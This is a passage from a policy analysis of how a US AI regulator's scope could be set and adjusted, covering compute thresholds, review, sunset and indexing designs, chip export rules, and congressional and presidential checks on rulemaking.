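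Industry influence is just as hard to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reports that asset managers and insurers applauded the March proposal, which would make designation "all but impossible". Their support is evidence that they benefit, but it doesn't show that they persuaded the Council.

### Derivatives before 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Two parties can trade one on an exchange or agree on it privately (over the counter). In 1993, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exempted many private contracts called swaps from most of its rules. Congress had given it the power to do so a year earlier, so the regulator chose to leave this gap.

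In May 1998, the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the market had changed enough to need new rules. The Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. Their best argument was that the paper could put existing swaps in legal doubt. Federal law banned most futures contracts made outside an exchange, so if the CFTC suggested that swaps were futures, the losing side of an existing swap might try to avoid paying.

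Congress temporarily barred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from making new rules on swaps, and its chair, Brooksley Born, left in 1999. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 then removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the authority of both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so after that neither regulator could have closed the gap itself.

The face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, although the money at risk was far smaller. AIG had sold a kind of swap that worked like insurance on mortgage investments, and could not pay when the investments lost value. The government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. In 2011, the official inquiry concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, but four of its ten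 members dissented. Congress gave regulators broad power over swaps in 2010.

Born had only asked questions when the opposition began, so slow procedure does not explain this gap. Large banks lobbied against regulation, and senior officials opposed it. Industry influence can leave such a gap, but so can honest misjudgment, and at least some of those officials sincerely believed that the market could police itself. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work.

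The case also suggests that gaps get harder to close with time. By 1998, so many contracts depended on the exemption that even raising the question seemed dangerous. An AI regulator that left a type of model uncovered for years could face the same argument from every company that had built products on it.

### Staff and money for an AI regulator

The United States has no regulator for frontier models yet. The closest body is a small testing office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power over any law's scope, but its condition is a useful guide to the resources a new regulator might have.

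IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2026 that the center would need more than five times its budget to carry out all the tasks that the Trump administration's AI plan gives it.

| Amount | Per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| The same with half of a two-year government loan | about $15 million |
| Authorization in a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 | $20 million |
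| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | $84 million |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of the center's British counterpart at about eight times the center's own, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The first comparison leaves the loan out of the US center's budget and the second includes it, so both imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

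Besides its funding problems, the center has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his replacement had resigned three months after taking over. The center still had no permanent head in November. ABC News reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings, while others think it could bring more attention and funding.

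Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The ban cannot have been complete, because NIST lists new draft guidance and later work on models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Still, the center seems to have less influence than its technical skill justifies. According to Transformer, the center tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before the government imposed export controls on them, but its results had little effect on the decision.

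A bigger budget would not fix all of this, because a lack of money could explain a short list of tests but not the removal of a director in his first week. Political hostility is also only a partial explanation, since the White House asked Congress for more money than the House committee approved.

The FRONTIER Act would bypass the center and give its powers to the new Under Secretary. Critics object that the bill barely establishes the Under Secretary's office. It authorizes no money for the office, whereas the June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center. It also gives the office no special power to hire technical experts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists three sets of rules that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. Agencies expect even a single rule to take about that long at best, and the Under Secretary would also have to recruit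 staff in that time.

Reviewing the bill's thresholds would add to that work. Every two years, an overstretched Under Secretary could easily publish a short decision saying that no increase was warranted. Developers that had turned out to be harmless would then stay covered.

A regulator allowed to replace compute with a measure of capability would need even more expertise. The center agreed in February 2025 to develop tests with Scale AI. Their first benchmark, 600 questions on chemistry with both helpful and harmful uses, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI believes it could now repeat the process in other fields. But a legal definition based on capability would need many such tests, and the regulator would have to replace them as models improved.

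### Which error costs more?

The cost of too wide a scope depends mostly on the duties that come with it. Suppose a lower threshold would add 20 developers, and reporting would cost each of them $1 million a year, or $20 million in total. If the law aims to prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion, the wider scope pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of that accident by at least 2 percentage points. For a $100 billion accident, a cut of 0.02 percentage points is enough. If the law instead required licensing that cost each developer $50 million a year, the wider scope would have to cut the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident by at least 1 percentage point.

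These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the regulator can disagree about its scope. Someone who expects AI accidents to be very large will accept a lot of unnecessary reporting to avoid a gap, unless they doubt that reports prevent accidents.

Overbroad rules and gaps also cause harm at different times. An overbroad rule costs companies money every year, and they can ask a court or the next administration to remove it. Some of its harm is invisible, such as a product that a start-up never builds. A gap may cause no harm for years, so officials who leave one open usually look right until something goes wrong. The damage may then be impossible to reverse.

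Nobody appears to have measured whether regulators more often overreach or neglect gaps they could have closed. Peterson and Napolio, in *Regulatory Productivity in Federal Administration*, collected data on rulemaking under major federal statutes and argue that complaints of overreach rest on sensational and unrepresentative stories. Many complaints about neglect rest on such stories too, since people remember the failure to regulate derivatives because of the crisis that followed.

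A fair comparison would start with a sample of occasions when a regulator considered changing its scope, including those when it made no change. Researchers would then need to know what the staff recommended, who made the decision and what effects the product later had. Court records will not provide this sample, because companies sue when a regulator covers them but rarely when it leaves them alone.

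## Which rulemaking designs let scope change safely, and how have they worked?

A legislature that fears both overreach and neglect can specify when and how a regulator must reconsider its scope. Scholars call this adaptive regulation, meaning rules with a built-in plan for review and change as evidence arrives. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use a strict definition that requires a program to commit in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch and to systematically gather new facts for that review.

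They examined 32 American initiatives meant to revise old rules, and only five qualified. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programs gathered evidence or changed rules, but not both. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but the staff they interviewed knew of no rule the agency had adjusted as a result.

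Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every President since the 1970s has called for reviews of old rules, but progress has been slow. They partly blame a poor match between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. A review can check whether a rule is still relevant, look for ways to improve it, or draw lessons about regulation in general, and an office that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at the others. For an AI threshold, the three jobs might be checking whether 10^26 FLOP still separates out the models that matter, choosing a better number, and finding out whether compute predicts danger at all.

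Some adaptive designs leave changes to the agency's discretion, while others put a formula in the law so that officials only have to do the calculation. A formula is quicker and less open to lobbying, but it accounts only for the facts its drafters thought to include. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered adaptive approaches for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, all fields where regulators have to act before they know much.

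### Scheduled reviews

The air quality standards in *Whitman* are probably the most developed American example. In 1977, Congress told the EPA to review each standard by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The agency's scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and other officials then decide whether to recommend a new standard.

The EPA has rarely kept to the five-year schedule. For particulate matter, the fine soot and dust that causes most of the harm from air pollution, the law called for nine reviews by the end of 2020, and the agency completed five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. It left its lead standard unchanged for 30 years, then cut the limit to a tenth of its old level in 2008 after environmental groups won a court order. McCray and colleagues found that several reviews began only after lawsuits like this one, though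 they suggest that five years may be too short for the science.

Even though the reviews came late, they led the EPA to tighten some standards, relax others, and change which particles it measured. It began with all suspended particles, moved to those under 10 micrometers across, and later added a limit on those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles to more harm. An AI regulator would need to make a similar change if training compute stopped being a good measure of danger. Congress funded ten years of research on particles to inform the coming reviews. A known review date gives scientists and their funders a reason to study a question that would otherwise seem settled.

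In all five programs, one group assessed the evidence and another changed the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot rewrite the Federal Aviation Administration's rules. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them. The FRONTIER Act would instead have one Under Secretary review the thresholds and decide whether to raise them.

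McCray and colleagues also found no agency enthusiastic about correcting its own rules. Officials said they barely had the resources to write new ones. They also had better reasons, since companies are less willing to comply with a rule that may soon change, and reversals can look like weakness. The pressure for review came from outside, usually from Congress. So a statute that merely allows an AI regulator to review its threshold will probably produce few reviews. One that sets a deadline and lets outsiders sue to enforce it should produce more, though probably late. Delays would do more harm in AI than in air pollution, because the technology changes much faster.

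### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed by 1981. By 1990, about a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended theirs, largely because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas has kept its system, in which a commission reviews each agency about every 12 years, and has abolished some agencies and merged others. At the federal level, Boin and colleagues found that agencies created with an expiry date were far more likely to be abolished.

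But a sunset clause can end a program that nearly everyone wants to keep. A federal program required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend it. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed that week.

Officials may also find a way around the expiry. The main American statute on export controls lapsed in August 2001, and Congress did not replace it until August 2018. For those 17 years, Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, still listed the 2001 emergency order among the legal bases for its *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025.

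The effect of an expiry date on an AI threshold depends largely on what replaces the old number. If nothing does, covered companies are freed from their duties when the threshold expires, so they benefit from delaying a decision. If the threshold drops from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, companies with models between those two levels have a strong reason to press for a decision. Drafters should choose a default they could accept if no decision is made in time.

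### Automatic indexing

Indexing changes a number in the law according to a published statistic. American merger law uses an indexed size threshold to determine which mergers companies must report to the government before completing them. Congress set the threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2000, while inflation and economic growth brought more and more small deals under the requirement. It then raised the figure to $50 million and told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year, from 2005, in line with gross national product. By 2026 it had reached $133.9 million. The yearly changes have required no further action from Congress, and few people outside merger law notice them.

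This works because government statisticians publish gross national product and no merging company can influence it. But the formula adjusts only for the size of the economy, so it would still raise the threshold if small mergers became more harmful to competition.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* included an indexed threshold. It controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if it was trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model, which let the threshold "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it. The reasoning was presumably that controlling a model makes little sense when foreigners can download one that is just as good.

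A separate formula covered models that a company built on someone else's open-weight model. According to the National Law Review, they stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model took 4×10^26 operations, a company could add up to 10^26 without needing a license. The fixed minimum kept the limit from falling too low if open-weight models were small.

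To apply either formula, a company had to know how much compute its competitors had used to train their open-weight models. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested that this comparison could be daunting and noted that companies could ask BIS to classify a model for them. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well the formulas would have worked.

### Temporary measures

A regulator can also act quickly for a limited time and then make its case for a permanent rule, as the Attorney General could with the temporary drug listings in *Touby*. Britain's FCA can similarly restrict the sale of a financial product without consulting anyone first, but the restriction lasts at most 12 months and the FCA cannot renew it.

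The FCA used this power after the 2019 collapse of London Capital & Finance, which had sold risky "mini-bonds" to more than 11,000 people. From January 2020, it temporarily banned the mass marketing of such products to ordinary investors. It consulted during the year, then made the ban permanent from January 2021 and extended it to some similar listed bonds, so the consultation was more than a formality. A temporary restriction on a complex kind of bank debt in 2014 also led to permanent rules a year later. Since both temporary measures became permanent in some form, it is unclear how readily the FCA would let one lapse.

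The EU's securities agency has a shorter limit on its temporary bans but can renew them. In 2018, it banned the sale of binary options, which are bets on prices, to retail investors for three months. It renewed the ban three times and let it end in July 2019, by which time most national regulators had adopted their own bans. The short periods meant that the agency had to review its evidence every quarter and justify keeping the ban.

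If an AI regulator used a temporary measure to cover a model below its threshold, 12 months would be long enough to test whether the model was dangerous. A limit on renewals is important because temporary measures can otherwise last for years.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few companies test products under relaxed rules and close supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a well-known sandbox for finance in 2016. A company applies with a plan for a small test, and the FCA may give it a restricted license, waive some rules or promise not to take enforcement action over agreed conduct. The FCA can waive only its own rules, so a company that carries on a regulated activity still needs authorization.

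In the first year, 146 companies applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 were ready to test. About 90 percent of the companies in the first group that finished testing went on to a wider launch. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche compared companies that had entered the sandbox with similar ones that had not yet done so. They found that entry raised the capital a company attracted by about 15 percent over the next two years. Investors evidently took acceptance as a good sign, or felt surer about how the FCA would treat the company.

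These results concern the companies' success. They do not show that the sandbox protected consumers or led the FCA to write better rules, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to widen or narrow a law.

An AI regulator could use a sandbox to test an exemption, for example by releasing ten developers from an audit requirement for a year and seeing what went wrong. The regulator would learn about common problems, such as errors in safety reports, but would learn little about rare disasters. If each developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that year, there would be only a 1 percent chance of one happening during the trial, and the regulator would almost certainly conclude that the exemption was safe.

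### Rules that take effect before comment

An agency that needs to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 116 major interim final rules (those with the largest economic effects) that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies invited comments on all but one and received them on 109.

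Agencies followed 52 of the rules with a later final rule, and in 49 of those cases they documented how they had considered the comments. The other 64 rules, or 55 percent, had no later final rule. Some of those dealt with the pandemic and may not have needed one. Still, interim rules often become permanent, and a company that objects may never get an answer.

Agencies justified 82 of the 116 rules with the good cause exception, most often by saying that delay would be contrary to the public interest. They cited the exception for military and foreign affairs for only three rules. In 53 cases, they cited other statutes that let them skip the usual steps.

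A gentler variant is the direct final rule, used for changes expected to be uncontroversial. The agency announces a date when the rule will take effect, but must withdraw it if anyone submits an adverse comment. GAO found 12 major examples, 11 of them Department of Energy standards for energy and water, and all 12 took effect. An AI regulator could use this procedure to adjust a revenue threshold for inflation. It would not work for lowering a compute threshold, because any company about to be covered could stop the rule by objecting.

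### Export controls on AI chips

BIS can move faster than most agencies because the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts most export control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require notice and comment, a 30-day wait and ordinary judicial review. BIS therefore does not need to show good cause for skipping notice and comment or the wait. The President must notify two congressional committees and explain the reasons before amending the regulations, but the committees cannot block the change.

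BIS used this freedom in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The *AI Diffusion Rule* required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It placed almost no restrictions on 18 close allies, kept tight limits on China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped how much computing power most companies in the rest of the world could buy. Small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) cites the White House's estimate that this was about 1,700 advanced chips.

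BIS's rule, *Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, but companies did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The rule's official record lists 67 comments and a comment period that closed that same week. BIS promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS had not said when it would come or what it would contain.

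That left an unenforced rule in the regulations for 18 months, and exporters disagreed about what remained of the older controls it had amended. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used the resulting gap to buy advanced chips without the required licenses, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, a little over a year after the rollback, BIS (2026) issued guidance explaining that its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did not cover sales to companies headquartered in China, because the license requirement for those sales predated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

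BIS issued its next interim rule in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, which did not count as exporting the chips to China. The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 chips by the White House's earlier conversion. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

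According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS made the text public on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, to get a license. BIS took 18 months to rescind the last rule, and it would have four weeks to read the comments and change this one before the license deadline.

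| Date | What BIS did | Effect on chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule | Worldwide licensing, with exceptions |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the rule | Fewer licenses needed, with some doubt about which |
| January 2026 | Let some chips for China qualify for case-by-case review | Licenses easier to get |
| May 2026 | Issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries | Confirmed that a 2023 requirement still applied |
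| November 2026 | Issued the remote access rule | Licenses for more data centers and five more countries |

The January 2026 change went in the opposite direction from the one in November. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that BIS had presumed it would deny licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now consider each application individually if the exporter met strict conditions. A company planning a data center in Malaysia, a project that takes years to build and pay off, therefore faced five significant announcements in 22 months.

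Some of these changes would have come even without the exemption from notice and comment, because a new President had different views on trade. A fixed threshold for remote access might also have become obsolete before an ordinary rulemaking finished. But the normal procedure would probably have prevented the diffusion rule from taking effect a week before a change of administration, and to repeal an ordinary rule, BIS would have had to explain early on what would replace it. The speed was most valuable for closing the remote access loophole, because advance notice would have let companies rush to buy chips.

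The exemption also did not leave the decision to experts at BIS. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. An AI statute that gave a regulator similar freedom because of its technical expertise might in practice give that freedom to the White House.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

A domestic AI law could avoid sudden reversals by combining indexing with limits. Suppose a statute tells the regulator to set the threshold every January at one tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, but never below 10^25 or above 10^27 FLOP. Only Congress can replace compute with another measure. If M is the largest known run, the threshold T is:

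T = M/10, but at least 10^25 and at most 10^27.

In January 2025, the largest known run was about 5×10^25 FLOP. A tenth of that is 5×10^24, so the minimum of 10^25 would have applied. A year later, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would have raised the threshold to 5×10^25. If Grok 4 is still the largest known run in January 2027, the threshold will stay at 5×10^25, which covers GPT-4.5 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

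Now suppose the largest run grows fivefold each year from 2027, and the compute needed for any given capability falls threefold.

| January | Largest known run | One tenth of it | Threshold | Compute needed to match the best model of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 5×10^26 |
| 2028 | 2.5×10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |
| 2029 | 1.25×10^28 | 1.25×10^27 | 10^27 | 5.6×10^25 |
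| 2030 | 6.25×10^28 | 6.25×10^27 | 10^27 | 1.9×10^25 |

For two years the formula keeps the law focused on developers near the frontier, as intended, although the threshold slips from a tenth of the largest run to a fiftieth by the end of each year. In January 2029 it reaches its maximum, and from then on it covers more models every year, as any fixed threshold would. At fivefold annual growth, the frontier crosses the hundredfold range from 10^25 to 10^27 in less than three years, so Congress would have to revisit the limits about that often.

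The last column is more troubling because, by January 2028, a developer could match the best model of a year earlier with 1.7×10^26 FLOP and stay below the threshold. If that older model was dangerous, a single routine update will have left new models with the same abilities outside the law. Like a raise-only power, the formula suits a law about frontier models better than one about a specific danger.

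A sudden efficiency gain makes this worse. Suppose that in early 2028 researchers publish a training method that cuts the compute needed for any capability twentyfold. Matching the largest model of the day, at 2.5×10^27, would then take only 1.25×10^26. That is half the threshold, so a new developer could match that model without being covered. Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest model's compute leaves a safety margin large enough for a tenfold gain, but not for this one. In January 2029, the formula would raise the threshold again if the leading companies kept making their runs larger.

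If they used the new method to save money instead, the threshold would still not fall, because the largest known run would remain in the record. Drafters could fix that by counting only runs from the previous 12 months. Even then, the minimum of 10^25 FLOP would leave out a dangerous model trained with 10^24. To cover that model without also covering harmless ones, the regulator would need a new measure, and under this statute it would have to wait for Congress to adopt one.

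The third way to distort the formula is to hide compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 2.5×10^27 FLOP during 2027 and keeps the figure secret. The largest known run is still 5×10^26, so the threshold for 2028 stays at 5×10^25 instead of rising to 2.5×10^26. Smaller developers whose models fall between those two thresholds keep duties they would otherwise have lost. The company should be covered too, but the regulator may struggle to prove it. If the regulator used outside estimates with a typical error of a factor of 2.2, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.1×10^26 to 5.5×10^26. This problem is realistic because many leading models already have no public compute figure.

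Exaggerating the size of a training run would be more dangerous than keeping it secret. If a company falsely announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would immediately rise to 10^27, and the law would no longer cover any model below that, including the company's own earlier ones.

The statute could deal with both tricks by basing the formula on confidential reports, with audits and penalties for false figures. Every developer above the minimum of 10^25 would have to report, whatever the current threshold, because the regulator cannot otherwise know who has the largest run. This second, fixed threshold would also go out of date, but a company that only has to report a number loses little by being covered unnecessarily.

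## Who checks a regulator that moves its own boundary?

A deadline or a formula can make a regulator reconsider its scope, but someone still has to stop a bad change. Suppose a federal AI regulator is allowed to move a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in either direction and lowers it to 5×10^25. If developers sue, a court will decide whether the statute allows the change, but judging whether the change is wise is mostly up to Congress and the President.

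### Why Congress cannot veto a rule alone

For about fifty years before 1983, Congress often let one or both chambers cancel an agency's action without the President's signature. Immigration law, for example, let the Attorney General suspend a deportation in cases of hardship and let either chamber reverse the suspension.

In 1974, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The House reversed the decision the next year, without debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House had legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution lets Congress legislate only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President.

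A veto by both chambers fails for the same reason if the President has no chance to sign or reject it. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a decision against such a veto, which Congress had used to block a rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose known defects.

Justice White warned in dissent that Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and losing control of the agencies. Drafters of AI laws face much the same choice. They cannot copy the EU's arrangement, in which either legislative body can block a delegated act on its own.

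### The Congressional Review Act

Congress recovered some control in 1996 with the Congressional Review Act. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect. Members then have 60 days of session to introduce a resolution of disapproval, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. If the President signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule is void, and the agency cannot issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it.

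Supporters see this as a way to catch agencies that stray from what Congress intended. Cramer (2026), a Republican senator's defense of the Act, cites its sponsors' warning that rules can be "surprisingly different from the expectations of Congress or the public".

But a President rarely wants to cancel a rule that his own appointees wrote. President Biden vetoed 11 resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. The Act therefore works mainly after the presidency changes parties. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days end, the period starts again in the next session, so a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 successful disapprovals by August 2026.

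| Year | Disapprovals | Whose rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton administration |
| 2017 | 15 | Obama administration, except one from an agency head whom Obama had appointed |
| 2018 | 1 | Obama administration |
| 2021 | 3 | First Trump administration |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden administration |
| 2026 | 1 | Biden administration |

Congress rarely disapproves agency rules. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, of which Congress had disapproved 22, or about 1 in 5,000.

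One of the 2025 resolutions cancelled a change of scope. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may supervise the "larger participants" in a market, and its statute lets it define them by rule. In late 2024, it issued a rule adding payment apps that handled more than 50 million transactions a year, and it expected the rule to cover about seven companies. Congress disapproved the rule in May 2025. The Bureau can still define larger participants, but it may no longer be able to include the companies it wanted to cover.

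Congress could overturn an AI regulator's lower threshold in the same way if the regulator finished the rule late in a presidential term. The Biden White House protected its main priorities by finishing those rules before the congressional review window opened in August 2024. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) finds that Congress disapproved only two of the rules that had no court deadline and that the White House reviewed and released after that date. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House review process.

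It is unclear how different a replacement rule has to be. If Congress cancelled a cut to 5×10^25 FLOP, the regulator might try 7×10^25, and companies would argue that the two rules were "substantially the same". Courts have rarely addressed that phrase. In 2025, a Sixth Circuit panel read it narrowly and upheld an FCC rule on data breaches, although Congress had cancelled a broader set of FCC privacy rules in 2017. The full court has agreed to reconsider the case (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*). A broad reading would be especially damaging for AI regulation, because a regulator could lose the power to make a reasonable adjustment years later, after models had changed.

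Congress also cannot use the Act to amend a rule. Members who thought that 5×10^25 was too low but 7×10^25 was about right would have to accept the rule or cancel it. Nor can Congress use the Act when a regulator leaves a dangerous gap open, because there is no rule to disapprove.

### Stretching the Review Act

The Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", so it should not apply to the designation of a single AI company. Congress ignored a similar limit in 2025. The EPA had granted California three waivers to set its own vehicle emission standards, and GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, concluded that the waivers were not rules. Congress disapproved them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions. A future majority could disapprove an AI designation the same way.

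Guidance is exposed to cancellation by Congress for longer than ordinary rules, because agencies often do not consider it a rule and so do not submit it to Congress. If a member asks GAO for an opinion and GAO disagrees with the agency, both chambers treat the date of the opinion as the date of submission. Congress used this route in 2018 to cancel a 2013 bulletin on car loans. If an AI regulator published guidance on which computation counts as "used to train" a model, Congress could cancel it a decade later. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to submit such documents when they issue them, which starts the period for congressional review.

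Starting the clock can also protect a bad decision. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Congress gets only one chance to disapprove a rule under the Act, so a failed attempt protects the rule from disapproval by a later Congress. Democrats have taken this risk in Trump's second term by asking GAO about his administration's unsubmitted actions. One resolution, against a policy limiting public comment on health department actions, failed 50–50 in the Senate. A rule's supporters could exploit the one-chance limit by arranging an early disapproval vote that they expected to fail.

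Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress after the 2026 midterm elections, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They could pass resolutions against the administration's rules, but President Trump could veto them. Until his term ends in January 2029, the Congressional Review Act will therefore probably not stop any change to the regulator's scope that he supports.

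### What the REINS Act would change

The proposed REINS Act would instead require Congress to approve each major rule before it took effect. According to Inside Government Contracts, the stated purpose of an earlier version that passed the House was to respond to a view that Congress had "excessively delegated" its power. The House passed another version in 2023.

A rule is major if it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, sharply raise costs for an industry or significantly harm competition or innovation. In the earlier example, a lower AI threshold adds 20 developers. That rule would probably take effect without a vote if the law required only reports, costing $20 million a year in total, but Congress would have to approve it if the law required licensing, at $1 billion a year. The bill would therefore require a vote on the most expensive expansions and let cheap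 ones take effect without one, which seems sensible.

The bill could also block useful corrections. A higher threshold that saved developers $100 million a year would count as a major rule under the present definition, so Congress would have to approve it. Versions of the bill have included a fast voting procedure and let the President put an urgent rule into effect for 90 days. A regulator could use that exception to cover a dangerous model, but 90 days is a short time to win approval from both chambers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on AI risk would go further by requiring a joint resolution for any new definition, whatever its cost.

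A White House official decides which rules are major, so under the REINS Act that official would effectively decide which scope changes Congress had to approve.

### The President's control

The same official heads the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before it adopts them. A 1993 executive order normally gives the office up to 90 days for each review. Its staff examine costs and benefits, collect objections from other agencies and check whether the rule fits the President's priorities. They can send a rule back to the agency, and companies and advocacy groups can ask to meet them.

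This review could catch mistakes in an AI threshold. The Defense Department might point out that a lower threshold would cover its contractors, or the Energy Department might know that a particular capability now takes less compute. But the office works mostly out of public view, so outsiders may not learn why a threshold changed. It also has little to review if the regulator proposes nothing.

Independent agencies, such as the FTC, were long exempt from White House review of their regulations. President Trump ended that exemption by executive order in February 2025, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also binds executive branch employees to the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. If an AI commission interpreted "used to train" broadly, the Attorney General could now overrule it before any court heard the case.

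The Supreme Court strengthened this control in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC's founding law let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

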